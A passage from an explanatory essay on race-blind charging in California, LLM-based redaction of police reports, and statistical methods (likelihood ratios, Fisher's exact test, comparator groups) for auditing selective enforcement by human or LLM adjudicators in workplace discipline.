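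Compliance was uneven at first. In *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging*, Katz (2025) told Los Angeles County's prosecutors to expect the new process about two months after the legal deadline. Poggio reports that San Francisco, where the idea began, said it needed another $1.4 million and about seven staff before it could comply.

### Redaction by LLM

Fixed patterns need adjusting for every area, and California has about 600 law enforcement agencies. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026, *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*) therefore built a replacement, bc2, that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One program extracts the text from the page, GPT-4.1 picks out the narrative, and a second request to GPT-4.1 replaces the race-related details. Software then compares the two versions and rejects the output if GPT-4.1 has changed much besides those details. Prosecutors used bc2 on at least 119,030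 cases in 2025.

Walia and colleagues tested it on 1,067 police reports from 88 jurisdictions. After redaction, 3.3% of the narratives still contained information that the law requires offices to hide, or 6.7% if places are counted too. An early version failed on 30%, partly because it missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The researchers fixed such errors and measured the improvement on the same reports, so the error rate on new reports may be somewhat higher. They used another LLM, GPT-5.5, to find the leaks and corrected its counts with a sample of human judgments.

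They also tested the law itself by measuring how well a statistical model could identify non-white suspects within a county from the kinds of information each rule leaves visible.

| What the reader can see | AUC |
|---|---|
| The full narrative | 0.821 |
| What remains under California's rule | 0.702 |
| What remains under bc2's stricter rule | 0.627 |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 |

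Perfect compliance with California's rule would close about 41% of the gap between 0.821 and 0.529, which is the signal that redaction could remove. Also redacting locations and more physical features, as bc2 does, would bring that to about 66%. These figures assume error-free redaction and depend on an LLM's ratings of the clues in each report. Even so, they suggest that an office could follow the law exactly and still leave prosecutors a fair idea of the suspect's race. An employer who hides names from an LLM adjudicator would face the same problem with job titles, shift patterns and turns of phrase.

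It is still unclear whether any of this changes who gets charged. Yolo County, which adopted the software in 2021, found no statistically significant difference in charging by race, according to Poggio, but a small difference is hard to detect. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomised trial under the same title as the pilot study, *Blind Justice*, and planned for about 49,000 cases at five sites. They calculated that this would give them an 81% chance of detecting the near-removal of a 2.75-percentage-point gap. The San Francisco pilot had just over 400 blind reviews. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that a randomised trial had recently ended, but they gave no results.

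### When someone has already chosen the target

Blind prosecutors can only judge the cases that reach them. Suppose two groups of 10,000 drivers break traffic rules equally often, but police stop 500 drivers from the first group and 100 from the second. If blind prosecutors charge half of the drivers stopped in each group, they will charge 250 people from the first and 50 from the second, even though they treat every case even-handedly.

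Public defenders make this objection to California's law. The San Francisco Public Defender's Office's *SFPD officers’ stop, use of force, and arrest of Black man* (2026) says that Black men made up about 3% of the city's population but 14% of police traffic stops before the city limited pretext stops like the one in *Whren*. Population is a crude benchmark because it doesn't show who was driving or how. But if police stop one group on weaker evidence, hiding race from the prosecutor later won't undo that. Equal charging rates could then conceal unfairness, because fair prosecutors would drop a larger share of that group's cases.

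The limit is clearer with an LLM adjudicator. Even if Ruth's manager had removed her name, sex and job title from her messages before uploading them, the manager would still have known whose they were, and the chatbot would still have found the customer's phone number.

### A safeguard for each choice

An enforcer makes several choices on the way to a punishment, and each needs its own safeguard.

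| The enforcer's choice | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whose file to examine | Random draw, or a trigger fixed in advance | Managers override the draw or arrange the trigger |
| What to look for | One specific charge, written down before the search | The enforcer already knows what the file contains |
| Whether there was a breach | Hidden identity | Other details give the person away |
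| Whether to punish it | The same search run on comparable people | The enforcer decides who is comparable |

A random draw is easy to audit. If a firm randomly draws 50 of its 1,000 employees' files, the chance of drawing all five of a manager's critics is about one in four million. An auditor who sees all five on the list can safely conclude that the draw wasn't random. Such a system can weaken in practice, as it did in the San Francisco pilot. Researchers there randomly selected up to 20 felony cases a day for blind review, but a supervisor could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the blind stage, and most cases never went through it.

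Random checks can't replace investigations, because a firm has to act when a customer reports a theft. A fixed trigger is more realistic there, such as opening a file whenever someone outside the management chain makes a specific allegation. People can abuse triggers too, as coordinated reporting campaigns on Bluesky show, but an allegation at least supplies a charge, and investigators can limit their search to it.

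Majority votes and paired questions steady the adjudicator's verdict on a file, but they don't affect how the file got there.

### What a finding is worth

Fixing the charge in advance does more than limit a manager's curiosity. It changes how much a finding reveals about the person. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = share of real wrongdoers found in breach ÷ share of ordinary staff found in breach

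Suppose a firm is worried about employees who sell customer data. An adjudicator checks everyone's files against all 200 rules in the firm's code and finds at least one breach by 95% of the data sellers and 87% of ordinary staff. Data sellers are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely as ordinary staff to be found in breach (0.95 ÷ 0.87). A ratio of 1 would mean that the finding carried no information, so this finding is almost no evidence that someone sells data, even if the breach is genuine.

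Suppose the firm writes down a single charge, selling customer data, before anyone opens a file. The adjudicator detects 80% of the sellers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The ratio of these two rates is 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16.

Suppose 100 of the firm's 1,000 employees sell data, an implausibly high number that keeps the arithmetic simple. The broad search flags 95 sellers and 783 others, so a flagged employee has an 11% chance of being a seller, compared with 10% for an employee picked at random. The search for one charge flags 80 sellers and 45 others, so a flagged employee has a 64% chance of being a seller.

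The ratio falls quickly as the enforcer adds charges. In the table, each extra charge is unrelated to selling data and independently catches 5% of everyone.

| Charges searched | Sellers found in breach of something | Others found in breach of something | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| 5 | 84% | 23% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 87% | 40% | 2.2 |
| 40 | 97% | 87% | 1.1 |

Real breaches overlap, so the true decline would be slower. The extra charges do harm mainly when the firm reports only that the search "found violations". If it reports every result separately, a reader can see that the employee broke the rule on lateness but not the one on selling data.

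The charge has to be narrow as well as early. A manager who writes down "unprofessional conduct" before the search hasn't limited the search, because most files contain something that fits. And if Ruth's manager had already heard about the phone number, they could have written down exactly the right charge and passed this test. To catch that, a reviewer would have to check what happened to other people who did the same thing.

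### Comparing people who broke the same rule

Suppose Ruth's firm cited her for sending a colleague a customer's phone number. It then searches everyone's messages for the same breach and finds that 40 people committed it. Five of them, including Ruth, had complained about discrimination.

| | Disciplined | Not disciplined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had complained | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Had not complained | 3 | 32 | 35 |
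| Total | 7 | 33 | 40 |

The firm disciplined 80% of the complainants and 9% of the others. With such small numbers, that might be bad luck. Fisher's exact test works out how bad the luck would have to be, by imagining that the firm had picked its seven people by lot. There are 18,643,560 ways to pick seven people from 40. In 32,725 of them, the seven include exactly four of the complainants, and in another 595 they include all five:

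p = (32,725 + 595) ÷ 18,643,560 ≈ 0.002

The test is one-sided because it counts only results at least this bad for the complainants. A fair lottery would produce such a result about once in 560 tries.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the firm should have to offer a better one. For example, perhaps the complainants had shared dozens of numbers and the others one each, or four of the five worked for a strict manager who disciplined everybody. The test can't distinguish these explanations from retaliation. A p-value of 0.002 doesn't mean that there is a 0.2% chance that the firm is innocent, because that chance also depends on how common retaliation is and how well the innocent explanations fit the facts.

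The result is also weaker evidence about Ruth than about the group. At the rate for people who hadn't complained, we would expect about 0.4 disciplinary cases among the five complainants. The firm probably punished most of the four because of whatever set the complainants apart, but we can't tell from the table which ones.

An auditor can also keep searching until something turns up. Someone who tests 20 unrelated groupings, such as complainants, union members and part-timers, has about a 64% chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. A p-value of 0.002 would be fairly strong evidence even then, since luck would produce one that low in only about 4% of such searches. The auditor should still write down the comparison first, for the same reason that the manager should write down the charge first.

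Even defendants who have the comparators that *Armstrong* requires must also prove purposeful discrimination to establish an equal protection violation. Chien, Ball and Sundstrom explain in *Proving Actionable Racial Disparity Under the California Racial Justice Act* that, under the Supreme Court's decision in *McCleskey v. Kemp*, even a large and statistically significant racial disparity isn't enough without that proof. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants win without proving intent if the evidence as a whole shows a significant difference in charging, conviction or sentencing. The Committee on Revision of the Penal Code's *Staff Memorandum 2025-08* (2025) confirms that this evidence can be statistical.

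The state has some of the data needed for such claims. The Judicial Council of California (2025) compared the outcomes of felony arrests from 2014 to 2024 for defendants with similar legal and demographic characteristics in the available data, and found signs that some racial disparities were shrinking. But records that begin with an arrest leave out people who did the same thing and were never arrested. A firm that checks all its staff for a particular breach can count everyone found to have committed it, including those it never pursued.

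### Whether a model would notice

An LLM adjudicator might conceivably object, unprompted, that others have broken the same rule without punishment. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Blind Refusal*. They wrote 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule and gave them to 18 model versions from seven families. The rule was sound in some requests and defective in others, and selective enforcement was one of the defects. One example is a street vendor fined for trading without a permit while dozens of others on the same block trade without one.

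The models discussed whether the rule still deserved obedience in 57.5% of the cases with a defect and 4.5% of those without. So they can often tell when something is wrong with a rule or its use. But the 57.5% covers every kind of defect, from military juntas to medical emergencies, and doesn't show how often the models recognised selective enforcement. The figure is probably also too high, because human reviewers found that the LLM scoring the replies gave too much credit for engaging with the defect.

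These cases were also much easier than an adjudicator's. Pattison and colleagues kept only those in which the unfairness was obvious, and the person asking described it. They rejected cases that rested on a single comparison, such as a musician held up at a checkpoint that an orchestra had passed through, because the orchestra might have had its papers in order. An adjudicator that receives only Ruth's messages has nothing to compare them with, so it could not detect selective enforcement even if it understood the concept perfectly.

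### Searching everyone to protect one person

To find the 40 people who shared phone numbers, Ruth's firm had to search the messages of all its staff, most of whom nobody had accused of anything. The search was intrusive, and it could also do harm. The firm might respond to Ruth's claim by disciplining the 32 people it had spared along with the one complainant, which would make its enforcement equal but discourage staff from complaining.

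A firm can make these checks much less intrusive. It can estimate the base rate of violation from a sample. If 5% of staff would be in breach, a random sample of 100 files will usually put the figure between about 1% and 9%, far below 87%. A comparator test needs more files, because the same sample would contain only about four of the 40 people who shared a number. For that test, the firm could have an outsider search for only the one breach, replace names with codes, and report only the counts. It could also promise in advance not to punish anyone the comparison identifies, except in cases of serious harm, because employees would otherwise have good reason to oppose an audit meant to protect them.

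Prosecutors' offices told the developers of California's software that blind review added about 20% to the time they spent on a case, though Poggio describes the figure as anecdotal.

### Who picks the comparators, and who runs the audit

The p-value of 0.002 depends on treating all 40 people as comparable, and either side could change it with correct arithmetic by choosing a group that gives the result it wants. The firm could argue that only staff in Ruth's own department count, which would leave five of the 35 others, including the three it disciplined. Comparing four out of five with three out of five raises p to 0.5. Ruth's lawyer could instead add 60 people who had once forwarded a customer's email signature, none of whom the firm disciplined, and p would fall to about 0.00004.

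There's no formula for choosing the right comparison group. Department might matter, but only if departments have different rules about customer data. The best protection is to have someone define the group before learning who was disciplined, using only facts that the rule makes relevant. Here those facts might be how many numbers a person shared, how sensitive the numbers were and whether anyone had warned the person. If the result holds under several reasonable definitions, the choice of definition matters less.

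The harder objection is that the operator may control the whole audit. An operator that picks the sample, the comparators, the model and the number of runs can rerun the audit until it passes. This is the same problem as a manager rerunning a file until it fails. Prompt logs help only if the operator can't edit them or leave runs out.

California's experience suggests that self-reporting is a weak substitute for testing. Prosecutors' offices told Walia and colleagues that redaction had been incomplete in 0.698% of reports, while the researchers' own test found details that should legally have been redacted in 3.3%. The two figures cover different documents, and GPT-5.5, which did the checking in the test, was strict and counted some borderline details as leaks. But offices can report only the leaks someone notices, and a prosecutor reading quickly has little reason to look for them.

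Walia and colleagues also built the tool they tested. They partly address the concern this raises by making the tool open-source, so others can repeat the work, and by publishing findings that reflect badly on the law it was built to serve. A private employer has no duty to do either, and doesn't usually do so. An employee in Ruth's position would need a tribunal, a regulator or a union agreement to make the firm let someone it doesn't control do the sampling and the search.
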